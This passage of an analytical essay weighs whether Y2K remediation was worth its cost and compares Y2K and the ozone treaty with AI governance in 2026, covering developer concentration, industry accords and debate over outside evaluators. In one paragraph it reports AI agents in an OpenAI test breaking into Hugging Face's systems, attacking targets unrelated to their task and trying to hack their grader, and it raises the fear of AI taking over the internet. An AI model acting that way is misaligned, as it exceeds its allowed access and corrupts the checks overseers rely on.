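But the date did little to make people start early. When de Jager raised the problem with his boss at IBM in 1978, the reply was that it was 22 years away and somebody would fix it by then. The US Social Security Administration began work in 1989, which was unusually early. The market research company IDC estimated American spending for each year, in billions of dollars:

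| 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 15.5 | 27.3 | 31.9 | 28.9 | 5.2 | 0.6 |

More than half of Y2K spending came in the last two years before the deadline, and only 4 percent in 1995. In November 1998, 39 percent of the federal government's critical systems were still not ready.

Starting late was less dangerous than experts had expected. In 1996 they estimated that repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code and thought a shortage of programmers would push this above $4 by 1998. The cost fell to a few cents because programmers developed tools that found and fixed most of the faults automatically. Late starters could also learn from others' tests. For example, engineers spent about a year checking lifts before concluding that they were not a problem. Those who waited benefited, but they could not have known in 1996 that they would.

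### Faults found before 2000

The best evidence that the repairs mattered comes from systems that failed when their owners tested them. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at a car plant in Michigan to 31 December 1999. The security system would not let anyone in or out, and the machines that recorded working hours stopped. In Sweden a nuclear utility tried the date 1 January 2000 on a reactor's computers, which did not recognise it and shut the reactor down. Britain's defence ministry found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. Los Angeles County checked thousands of systems and estimated that about 60 percent would have stopped.

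Other failures happened in ordinary use before 2000, because many programs handle future dates. One insurer sent renewals for cover running from 1996 to 1900. In December 1999, card machines supplied by the bank HSBC began rejecting valid cards because the machines checked dates four working days ahead. Retailers said they lost $5 million in sales.

A related fault occurred at an aluminium plant, where a control system calculated the date by subtracting the number of days already counted from 366. On 31 December 1996, the 366th day of a leap year, the result was zero. The system accepted only positive numbers, so it immediately shut the plant down, which damaged equipment and delayed production. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its staff learned of the fault in time and took manual control.

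These cases show that unrepaired systems would have failed, but not how long the failures would have lasted. Owners could have corrected some failures within hours. Thomas also got several of his examples second-hand, some of them from consultants who had sold Y2K work.

The case is weaker for embedded chips, which caused much of the public alarm. In late 1998 and early 1999 experts expected 2 to 3 percent to fail, but by the end of 1999 test results pointed to 0.001 percent. Koskinen replied that the search was still useful because it led engineers to the computers that collected information from the chips. At airports, for example, the system that controlled the runway lights used the date, even though the chips in the lights did not.

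### Faults that got through

The most serious documented failure was in tests for Down's syndrome in Sheffield. Nine hospitals used a program called PathLAN, which had worked well for ten years. From January 2000 it calculated pregnant women's dates of birth incorrectly. A mother's age strongly affects the risk of Down's syndrome, so the test results were wrong. According to Thomas, more than 150 women received wrong results, and some who were at high risk were told they needed no further tests. Nobody discovered the fault until a health visitor noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

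The PathLAN failure is a strong argument against fixing systems only after they fail. That approach depends on someone noticing a failure quickly, but PathLAN kept running, displayed no absurd date, and produced believable results. By the time anyone questioned them, it was too late to repeat the tests.

Some of the worst problems came from the repairs. A faulty fix stopped the Pentagon from processing data from intelligence satellites for two and a half hours, and the attempt to correct it left very little data available for several days. An Australian utility that had rushed to install a new system could no longer send accurate bills or collect payments. It ran out of money, and the state government had to rescue it.

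Most other faults were small. A bank problem delayed $50 million in payments from Medicare, the American health programme for older people, by one day. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250, as if a film had been rented for 100 years. Thomas also lists 15 shutdowns of nuclear reactors, but the news report behind this figure is no longer online. The Senate Special Committee lists minor faults at seven nuclear plants, none of them in safety systems. Its international list also includes problems at plants in Japan and Russia.

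Nobody has a complete list of Y2K faults, because organisations had no reason to publicise their mistakes. Thirty-two countries, including Britain, reported no incidents to the international centre, although journalists had found many there. On the other hand, the committee could not confirm that every fault on its own list was due to Y2K.

### What the work cost

All the totals are rough, partly because companies often replaced old computers that they would have replaced within a few years anyway. The main estimates are these:

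| Estimate | Covers | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8.5 billion | US federal government | Koskinen | Leaves out companies and local government |
| $100 billion | United States, 1995–2001 | Brown and Campbell | Could be anywhere from $50 to $150 billion |
| $114 billion | United States, 1995–2001 | IDC | Omits legal fees and chips outside computer equipment |
| $150–225 billion | United States | Gartner, a research company | The Senate committee quotes it without a method |
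| $200 billion | World | Koskinen | Assumes that the United States spent about half |
| $320 billion | World | IDC | Includes a higher American figure than IDC's estimate above |
| $300–500 billion | World | Thomas | Not well evidenced, as he says himself |

The federal figure is the most reliable because agencies reported their spending to the White House budget office every quarter. Brown and Campbell combined surveys of companies with listed companies' disclosures to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Their estimate comes to about $365 per American. The world totals are much less reliable, and Koskinen dismissed early forecasts of $300 to $600 billion as "pretty much guesses".

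The benefits are harder still to measure. The US Commerce Secretary, William Daley, said that doing nothing would have cost "far greater" sums, according to Government Executive's *Y2K costs government, businesses $100 billion* (1999), but his department's report gave no figure for the damage avoided. The money also bought other things, such as newer computers and many organisations' first full inventories. A 2006 study in *Management Science*, cited by the National Research Council, found that companies that had invested heavily in computing before 2000 were better placed to do business online afterwards.

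## The view that most Y2K spending was wasted

The Australian economist John Quiggin correctly predicted that little would go wrong, in a September 1999 article headed "Y2K bug may never bite". Like Koskinen, he therefore has a record to defend. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) grants that the repairs prevented some fairly minor problems, but argues that governments and companies wasted most of the money they spent specifically on Y2K, and that the evidence for this was decisive by mid-1999.

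Quiggin thought organisations should repair in advance the few critical systems that have to run without a break, such as an aircraft's navigation system, and fix the rest only when they failed. He still held this view 25 years later in *Y2K*, though he accepted that the whole effort looked like a success to programmers in large organisations. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much of the work went beyond critical systems. Britain's defence ministry found over 30,000 vulnerable systems and considered about 1,700 of them, or about 6 percent, critical, according to the UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000). Critical systems may well have cost more to repair than the others, though.

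Quiggin had several reasons to think the rest could wait. Software has always been full of bugs, and its users are accustomed to working around them. Engineers design safety equipment to fail safely, so level-crossing gates drop shut when the power goes off. A device with an embedded chip that depended on the right date would already have stopped working the first time someone changed its battery and reset its clock.

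Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge University, recalls in *The Millennium Bug* (1999) that computer makers used to sponsor research, and that many papers claimed the average firm could not survive for long without its computers. Yet when a bomb in the City of London wiped out the systems of hundreds of firms in the early 1990s, nobody reported that any of them had gone out of business. Those firms, however, could buy new machines from suppliers whose own computers still worked. They might have found it harder to recover from a fault that hit everyone on the same morning.

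### Countries that did little

Quiggin's best-known example is Italy. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated later that year that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the bug was. In September, *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds* in the Los Angeles Times reported that a US Senate panel was particularly worried about breakdowns in China, Russia and Italy. In November, Taskforce 2000 advised British travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the New Year. Some Italian courthouse computers got prisoners' dates wrong by 100 years, but neither Italy nor Germany had serious trouble.

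A quiet New Year in a country that had made no repairs would be much better evidence that the danger was minor than a quiet New Year in a country that had repaired everything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks the bug was equally likely to be a grave danger or a minor one. In a country that made thorough repairs, the chance of a quiet New Year might be 90 percent if the danger was grave and 99 percent if it was minor. A quiet New Year would then lower that person's estimate of the chance of a grave danger only from 50 to 48 percent. In a country that made no repairs, the chance of a quiet New Year might be 10 percent if the danger was grave and 99 percent if it was minor, so a quiet New Year would lower the estimate from 50 to 9 percent.

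So it matters whether Italy really did nothing. Some people claimed that its government had spent only £1.6 million, but Gartner told Computer Weekly that this figure covered only the coordinating body's running costs (*Was Y2K a costly non-event?*). IDC put Italian public and private spending in 1999 at $2.5 billion. Thomas quotes a comparison in which Italy spent about $97 per telephone line and the United States about $195. The number of lines is a rough measure of how much digital equipment a country had.

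Much of Italy's Y2K work was apparently done without the government's knowledge. When the country's Y2K coordinator began checking with the main utilities, they told him "It's been fixed." Umpleby (2001), in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, explains that multinational companies had been working with the utilities and other key businesses. Motorola's $225 million Y2K budget paid for help to its Asian suppliers and for overtime to support paging and radio networks in Italy over the New Year, according to *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*. Some of the spending that protected Italy was therefore recorded as American.

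### Using other people's work

Late starters also benefited from what others had found. In mid-1999 the American chemical manufacturers' association and the EPA published a brochure that listed the systems at risk in a chemical plant and explained how to fix them, as Koskinen told the Office of International Information Programs. British Telecom shared its findings with telephone companies around the world. Many manufacturers gave away software patches, and Down To Earth criticises sceptics for overlooking these patches when they point to South Korea and Russia.

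Quiggin calls this piggybacking and raises two objections. If, as the official account held, people had to check vast numbers of individual devices, other people's checks should not have helped much. He also asks why Australia did not do the same as Italy if piggybacking worked.

In his first answer, he overlooks how many of those devices were identical. Umpleby says that only six to eight companies made the control systems that balance loads in power networks, water supplies and pipelines. Once one owner had found a fault and the manufacturer had written a patch, every other owner of that model could use it. This did not help with software that a bank had written for itself. The second answer is good advice for one country, but it would have failed if every country had followed it, because somebody had to test first. Koskinen believed that if everyone had waited until early 1999, the major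 banks would never have finished. Although repairs mostly benefited the organisation that paid for them, everyone could use what it had learned about what to repair.

Koskinen also pointed out that many power and telephone systems abroad had analogue controls, which the bug did not affect. Quiggin thinks this may be true of very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. He adds that if the official account were right, the worst problems should have occurred in countries that relied on old mainframes and programs from the 1970s.

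In the spring of 1999 people learned that the monitoring systems of nuclear reactors in Russia and Ukraine could not handle the year 2000, and American and European organisations helped to repair essential equipment. The automatic controls of fossil-fuel power stations there had faults too, but staff could and did run the stations by hand. Being less automated gave these countries a fallback that a more modern system might have lacked.

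### What the comparison can show

Y2K was poorly controlled as a "large-scale social experiment", which Umpleby calls it because societies around the world faced the same threat at the same time. Nobody assigned countries at random to repair their systems or wait, and those that depended least on computers had the most reason to wait. The countries that waited also received patches and advice from those that had not, so there was no untreated comparison group. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem says most repairs outside the United States simply set computer clocks back, which hid the fault and left it to be fixed later.

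The comparison shows that experts had misjudged the danger abroad. John Hamre, the US deputy defence secretary, said that Pentagon analysts may have assumed the rest of the world used computers the way Americans did. The comparison also suggests that the United States could have spent less. If Americans had spent only as much per telephone line as Italy did, they would have saved about half of their $100 billion, though Italy spent less partly because Americans had already paid for the tools. The comparison cannot show what would have happened if no country had acted.

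A large organisation could have produced much better evidence by leaving a random sample of its minor systems unrepaired. If it had 2,000 such systems, it could have left 200 unrepaired, recorded how many failed, how long staff took to notice and what each failure cost, and compared this with the cost of repairing the other 1,800. Even a public register of faults found in testing would have helped. Anderson complained in December 1999 that many organisations had "spent a fortune on the problem but refuse to share their findings".

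### Small firms and one university

Small firms were less prepared than large ones. The National Audit Office's *The Millennium Threat* (November 1999) reported that more than a quarter of British businesses with 10 to 249 employees had an identifiable risk and were not taking all the recommended steps. The British government later counted 86 percent of small and medium-sized firms as ready. Britain had about 250,000 businesses of this size, so around 35,000 may have entered 2000 unprepared. No wave of failures followed. In the United States, Nextgov's *One last Y2K lesson* (2000) mentions 4,000 small businesses that had problems because they had not downloaded compliant software. That is fewer than one in 5,000 of the country's small businesses.

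The President's Council replied that firms tend not to report problems they fix quickly. In surveys, more than 70 percent of companies had experienced Y2K faults before 2000, and the public had heard about almost none of these faults. Senator Robert Bennett made a similar point about other countries in Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, saying that many people were too embarrassed to talk about their problems. Quiggin quotes the Council's reply as evidence for his own view, because if small firms fixed their faults before anyone heard about them, fix on failure had worked for them.

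Quiggin is right about most of these faults, but some stay unreported because nobody has noticed them. He would use fix on failure for all systems except critical ones that must be available continuously, in real time. The program that produced wrong Down's syndrome results in Sheffield probably would not have been exempt. A safer test would be whether someone would notice a wrong answer before it did harm.

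Anderson's survey of his own university is stronger evidence for Quiggin's view than the count of small firms, because it describes what people found when they checked their systems. Cambridge had more than 150 departments, colleges and institutes, some of which treated patients or ran particle accelerators. Each listed its systems, then tested them or asked the suppliers about them. Most systems were fine. Many of the others needed only a new date typed in after the New Year, or had faults that their users did not care about. Some could not be repaired, including several radiation counters, three intruder alarms and two systems that controlled access to buildings. Anderson found that none of these would have caused a catastrophe. If an electronic door failed, for example, someone could fit an ordinary lock in half an hour.

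Anderson concluded that the university would not have been much worse off doing nothing, and that the average small business owner who had ignored the bug had probably "acted quite rationally". He wrote this three weeks before 1 January 2000, so hindsight did not influence him. But his conclusion assumes that suppliers would still have patched their products. They had patched all the major equipment that needed it, such as scanners, and he thought customers would surely have sued them otherwise. He was also still worried about banks, because he knew of systems without which trading was impossible.

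### The quiet year before

Quiggin also argued that some failures should have appeared early, because many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999. Gartner estimated that 35 percent of all failures would occur in 1999, which would leave nearly twice as many for 2000 and after. (Quiggin's later article gives the figure for 1999 as about 30 percent.) Since nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, he reasoned that the best estimate of critical failures for 2000 was also zero, even if all further repairs stopped.

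This is a good argument against mass failure, but it does not rule out a few serious failures. If the expected number of critical failures in 1999 was one, there was still a 37 percent chance of none, and the expected number in 2000 was about two.

The argument also came too late to save most of the money. By IDC's estimates, Americans had spent more than two-thirds of their Y2K total by the end of 1998. Stopping in mid-1999 would have saved less than a fifth. The quiet year also followed most of the repairs, so we cannot conclude from it that the earlier ones were unnecessary.

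### Why managers repaired too much

Quiggin does not think consultants created the scare. They profited from it, but in his view they only amplified a concern that already existed. He explains the spending by what individual managers stood to gain or lose:

| | The danger is real | The danger is small |
|---|---|---|
| Manager repairs everything | Nothing fails and the manager gets the credit | Nothing fails and the manager gets the credit |
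| Manager fixes on failure | Systems fail and the manager faces blame | The company saves money and the manager gets little thanks |

Suppose a $1 million repair prevents a failure that would cost $10 million. The repair is worthwhile if the chance of failure is 50 percent, but if the chance is 1 percent, the expected loss is $100,000 and the company wastes $900,000. A manager who would lose their job over a failure but not over a large bill will pay for the repair either way, so an outsider can't tell from the spending how likely the failure was.

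The threat of lawsuits made the imbalance worse. Jurors could easily understand Y2K, and companies could eliminate it if they spent enough, so a company that knowingly left a system alone would have been hard to defend. Quiggin thinks this helps explain why the panic was confined to English-speaking countries, where people rely more on suing for damages and news from the United States spreads quickly. But according to the Senate Special Committee, some analysts believed that Denmark and the Netherlands had spent as much per person as the United States.

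There is some direct evidence that managers behaved this way. Umpleby mentions the manager of a large British Y2K project who expected the effects to be small but did not tell his superiors, because he needed their commitment to get changes made. Koskinen defended the spending by saying he knew of no bank, power company or telephone company that thought it could have done just as well with half the money. But Quiggin's theory predicts the same answer, since managers had no reason to admit they had overspent.

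The behaviour of insurers is harder for Quiggin to explain. Robin Guenier, the head of Taskforce 2000, wrote in *Y2K aftermath* that no insurance company would cover Y2K except on nearly impossible terms, although in retrospect insurers could have made a lot of money. An insurer confident that the danger was small would have had reason to offer cover. But insurers avoid risks that might hit all their customers at once, so their refusal may show only that they were uncertain. Guenier compares the repairs to fire insurance, which isn't wasted just because the house doesn't burn down. The comparison is fair, but people can still pay too much for insurance, and he concedes that companies perhaps did.

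Fear of blame also cannot explain how the warning came to be accepted. In 1986 Anderson worked for a bank that was installing an accounting package with two-digit years. His boss warned senior management that it would start to fail in 1999. Management was furious, because the board had already approved the project, and his boss resigned in February 1987. Raising the alarm was risky then, and ignoring the problem became riskier only after auditors, regulators and the press had made it widely known.

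If Quiggin is right, Y2K is a weaker example of a heeded warning than it first appears. On his account, organisations acted because their managers expected to be blamed for doing nothing, and they would have done much the same about a smaller danger. He points out that almost no peer-reviewed research assessed how serious Y2K was, whereas decades of research on climate change have failed to move governments to vigorous action. But the same pressure would have protected people if the danger had been as bad as feared. Y2K therefore shows how to get organisations to act on a warning, but not how to get them to judge whether it is true.

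### Few official evaluations

Governments made little effort to find out whether they had spent the money well. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, and its Y2K office published a 17-page report that did not attempt to compare costs and benefits. Quiggin says that people would not have accepted it even as the annual report of a small local council. The final report of the US President's Council ran to about 30 pages without appendices and mostly described the Council's activities. According to GAO's *Y2K Lessons Learned*, American congressional auditors issued more than 160 reports and testimony statements, but these were about readiness rather than whether the right amount had been spent.

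The British government listed some 80 lessons and benefits from the Y2K work. It also estimated that a failure of the main tax collection systems could have cost up to ten times the £30 million spent on preventing it. At the upper figure, the work was worth the money if the chance of such a failure was more than 10 percent, but the government's report did not include an estimate of that chance.

Quiggin recommends proper evaluations after the event and an official sceptic, like the "devil's advocate" whom the Catholic Church once appointed to argue against candidates for sainthood. He doubts that either would have prevented the overspending on Y2K, but thinks they might have reduced it.

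### Why ozone is easier to judge

Even a careful evaluation would have faced a general problem with prevention. Aidan Davison, an Australian environmental researcher, told Slate in 2009 that if you succeed in avoiding a problem, "you then don't have the evidence that you've been successful". A repaired program no longer contains the fault, and no one can rerun the start of 2000 to see what would have happened without the repair.

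This is much less of a problem for ozone because some of the harm occurred before governments acted. Scientists could measure that harm, and they can still watch whether ozone recovers as chlorine declines. The same chemical reactions also occur throughout the stratosphere, whereas each bank or factory had its own programs. The main uncertainty about ozone is how much CFC people would have released without a treaty. With Y2K, people still disagree about both what others would have done and how much damage the bug would have caused.

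### Whether Y2K made people distrust later warnings

The evidence that Y2K damaged trust consists of examples and opinions. Thomas says people often cite Y2K as a reason to ignore expert warnings, including those about climate change. *Time to speak up against the doom merchants*, an article in Times Higher Education, cited the bug's failure to appear in an attack on environmental warnings. By 2009, according to Slate, the bug had become a joke and a standard warning against listening to cranks.

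These examples show that people use Y2K as an argument, but not that it changed anyone's mind. Someone who cites it against climate science may have rejected climate science anyway. To measure the effect, researchers would have needed to ask the same people before and after January 2000 how much they trusted expert forecasts.

Other reasons may also explain why Y2K did not make later warnings easier to act on. In *A precautionary tale*, Phillimore and Davison (2002) point out that the champions of action on Y2K included companies and governments that routinely oppose precautionary measures on the environment. Davison told Slate that people saw Y2K as a simple design error, which they could fix without giving up computers or changing how they lived. Climate change raises questions about what people should eat and how they should travel, so he doubted that the lessons of Y2K would apply to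 it.

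## The case that AI could follow the same path: few developers, who accept the warning

Climate change comes from billions of people burning fuel, whereas only a handful of companies would have to act on AI, because they train the most advanced models. Some people who worry about AI therefore think it resembles ozone depletion or Y2K more than climate change. In 2026 the heads of most of those companies also said publicly that the danger was real, which looks a lot like DuPont's change of position in 1986.

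### Ozone and Y2K as models for AI

*Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, calls Thomas's account of Y2K "an example of history that we should wish to repeat". The writer, who works on programming tools, fears an international race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. The writer sees COVID-19 as a practice run for that kind of problem, which humanity failed, but thinks Y2K shows that people can coordinate in time. The post gives much of the credit to the international Y2K centre, which is generous, since the centre itself said that others had solved the problem.

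The post and the comments below it also suggest why Y2K was easier than COVID-19. Owners could set a system's clock forward to see what would happen if they did nothing. A repaired system stayed repaired, whereas the virus mutated. Companies could do the work once, at any time over about three years, and one commenter thinks the same was true of ozone.

The first of these advantages is largely missing for AI. Developers can test the models they have, but they have no equivalent of setting a computer's clock forward to see how a much more capable model will behave. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

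Other people argue from the Montreal Protocol. On its anniversary in 2024, Tom Dlal praised the treaty on the Effective Altruism Forum as one of the greatest examples of international cooperation. One reader objected that it was "an exceptionally easy problem to solve", because a few companies made CFCs in a few plants and could easily switch to something else. Someone replied that AI is also concentrated, with a handful of leading companies in one country, so pausing them for a while "wouldn't actually be that hard". This commenter did not say that a pause was a good idea or that it would make AI safe.

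In a similar exchange, *#4. Can't cooperate to avoid AGI*, one commenter cites the ozone treaty as evidence that the world might cooperate, then asks how scientists could persuade it to do so faster, since cooperation on ozone took about 15 years. Another replies that CFCs never mattered much to the economy.

### How few companies would have to act

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The six companies that signed a safety accord at the White House in September 2026 give a rough count. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, which all train advanced models, and Nvidia, which sells the chips. All six are American, whereas in 1986 DuPont had large competitors in Britain, France and Germany. By this measure, AI development is at least as concentrated as CFC production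 was.

Even fewer companies make the chips. Nvidia is the largest designer, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones. TSMC buys its most precise printing machines from a single supplier, the Dutch company ASML. The chips are also expensive. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the price of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025, so 10,000 would cost over $300 million. Training a frontier model takes thousands of such chips and a lot of electricity, which makes it hard to hide.

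Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that believes superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could cause human extinction. They propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to restrict large training runs and some research. Governments would track new chips through the supply chain, which is concentrated in a few companies, and inspect the places that use them.

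An earlier paper, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), proposes banning the development of advanced AI everywhere except in one international laboratory. It cites an estimate that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could assemble enough computing power for a leading model. That is several times the number of companies that signed the accord, because the estimate includes organisations that could train such a model but don't.

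Concentration may also help less with AI than it did with CFCs. Damage to the ozone layer depended on the total amount released, so if companies with 90 percent of production had stopped, they would have prevented about 90 percent of new emissions. With AI, a single company could build a system that escapes human control, so if nine out of ten developers stopped, the tenth might still build such a system somewhat later.

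A careful developer is also exposed to the mistakes of careless ones. This is a disadvantage compared with Y2K, where companies that repaired their own systems mostly protected themselves.

One part of human control resembles Y2K. Millions of organisations each decide how much of their work to hand over to AI and whether to keep their staff able to do it themselves. Each would suffer from its own bad decisions, so auditors and customers could press it to be careful, as they did in the 1990s. But because so many organisations make these decisions, an agreement among five developers would not prevent the gradual dependence that Loeb describes.

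### Who accepted the warning in 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI was speeding up the development of the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

His other reason was an incident that summer, when a group of AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei wrote that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. If he was right, governments had far less time to act than the 13 years between Molina and Rowland's paper and the Montreal Protocol.

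By that evening, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had spoken against slowing down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called Amodei's plan for outside evaluators a "great idea" and promised to do the same.

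The United Nations took up the subject later that month. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) describes the week from the point of view of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI. A UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Altman and Amodei told the Security Council that countries should cooperate and set common testing standards. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

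A week later, on 29 September, Trump and the six companies signed the accord. It calls for companies to set up four layers of checks: internal controls on their models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. It creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

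Three leading developers then made statements on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for a law, including risk assessments, audits and limits on speed. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, endorsed a statement by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the British Prime Minister's Office (2026) summarised Burnham's principle as "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Hassabis had called for an AI standards body in July, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (Deutscher, 2026).

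These statements ask much more of others than they promise:

| Who and when | What they committed themselves to | What they asked of others |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September | Giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees | The same from other developers; shared limits on speed in democracies; coordination with China |
| Altman, September | Following Anthropic on evaluators; not selling shares to the public this year | Federal safety standards |
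| Six companies, White House accord | Four layers of checks, with no legal penalty | Possibly laws later on |
| Amodei, November | Training the next model at least six weeks late; a short wait before using new models in research | A law binding every frontier developer |
| Altman and Brockman, November | Never building superintelligence in a way that gives up human control | The same promise, shared limits and proof of safeguards |
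| Hassabis, November | Working with governments | Human oversight and safety standards that change as AI does |
| Burnham, November | A cabinet committee under his own chairmanship; new standards from the AI Security Institute and industry | A G20 agreement in 2027 |

(The details of Burnham's plans and Hassabis's reply come from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng, 2026).)

Anthropic's delay is the only entry in the second column that directly slows a model's training. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the company moved the start of training from November to January, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment (making the model behave as people intend).

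OpenAI's promise sounds stronger. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control. But an outsider could not easily tell if the company broke this promise. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on the OpenAI statement, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

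Governments can change limits and still enforce them, as the ozone treaty showed, so that criticism is too harsh. However, the treaty's members mainly tightened its limits when they changed them, whereas OpenAI's proposed limits would loosen as confidence in safety grew. Much would therefore depend on how strict the limits were at the start and who decided when confidence had grown enough to loosen them.

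The heads of most frontier developers have accepted the warning and publicly treat the danger as real. Experts are more divided. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents put the chance below 10 percent, though even a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe on that scale would be alarming. Opinion may have shifted since then. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

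The American government's position is mixed. The accord's checks imply that models might misbehave, but Trump wants companies to police themselves and refuses to slow them down. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that by early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. This inaction could last, as the five-year stall after the American ban on CFC sprays shows.

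### DuPont in 1986 and the AI companies in 2026

When DuPont first supported worldwide limits on CFCs in September 1986, it still had a slow transition in mind. Amodei's position is similarly moderate. He asks for a slower pace of AI development but calls stopping it "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then get ahead. DuPont announced the end of its CFC production 18 months after it came to support limits, so a cautious first position does not rule out a stronger one later.

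DuPont expected to earn more from substitutes than it had from CFCs. Anthropic and OpenAI have no such substitute and would be selling the same kind of product more slowly. But they could still gain from rules that hurt their competitors more than them. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed cost of audits, but the many companies that build small custom models cannot.

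Dave Karpf, a political communication scholar, makes a related criticism, although he wants tougher regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that he believes Amodei is sincere, but points out that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which is ahead in the race and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He thinks Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Amodei wrote that developers could coordinate a slowdown without losing their commercial advantage, and without the United States losing its lead. According to Basu, a leaked draft of Anthropic's share prospectus set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion and also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

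A company can profit from a true warning. DuPont stood to gain from limits on CFCs, and CFCs were destroying ozone. Self-interest is a better reason to doubt a company's proposed remedy than its account of the danger. DuPont, for example, wanted far more time than was safe for the ozone layer. So people who believe Amodei about the risk still have good reason to ask whether someone other than the developers should write the rules.

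DuPont had already lost much of its American spray-can business by 1986, though not by choice, and CFCs were a tiny part of its revenue. Advanced models are the core of Anthropic's business, so the same degree of restraint would cost it far more. Anthropic had given up some weeks of training time and some secrecy, and Amodei says it has also sacrificed revenue and parts of its lead many times. OpenAI put off its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so the delay did not leave it short of money.

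DuPont had another motive that the AI companies mostly lack, since it expected strict American rules whatever it did. In 2026 the White House opposed strict rules, so Amodei was asking for regulation that he could have avoided by keeping quiet. This is some evidence that he meant it, though a company risks little by asking for a law that the government is unlikely to pass.

Developers could slow down without a law, but each fears losing ground to the others. Competition law restricts some agreements between rivals, so they can't simply agree among themselves to slow down. Amodei says some of the coordination he wants would need government support. Altman thinks companies can start work on safety without an exemption from competition law. Governments solved this problem for CFC producers by imposing the limits themselves.

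### Inspectors without the power to refuse

Amodei compares outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Without government enforcement, he expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before it collapsed. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so evaluators on much lower salaries might hope to be hired by the company they inspect.

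Y2K supports his point about power, because auditors could refuse to approve a company's accounts. The White House accord also calls for an outside auditor, but a developer that fails the audit can still train and release its model. A failed audit could have similar consequences without a new agency if insurers, large customers or stock exchanges insisted on a clean report.

Karpf's objection is less convincing against inside access itself, because the ozone treaty's technology panels also relied on industry engineers. But those engineers came from rival companies, so they could challenge each other's claims, and they advised governments that could impose the cuts. Inspectors who work in one company at a time, with its permission, lack both advantages.

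### Rival governments

The comparison with ozone is weaker for governments than for companies. Britain and France resisted limits on CFCs to protect their industries, but no government thought CFCs would determine which country dominated the world. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", and said that slowing down would let China catch up.

China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's first essay as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world, and the ministry may have been objecting to this more than to the idea that AI could escape human control. John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar that restrictions by single companies or countries would not hold until China, the United States and the developers all joined the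 same talks.

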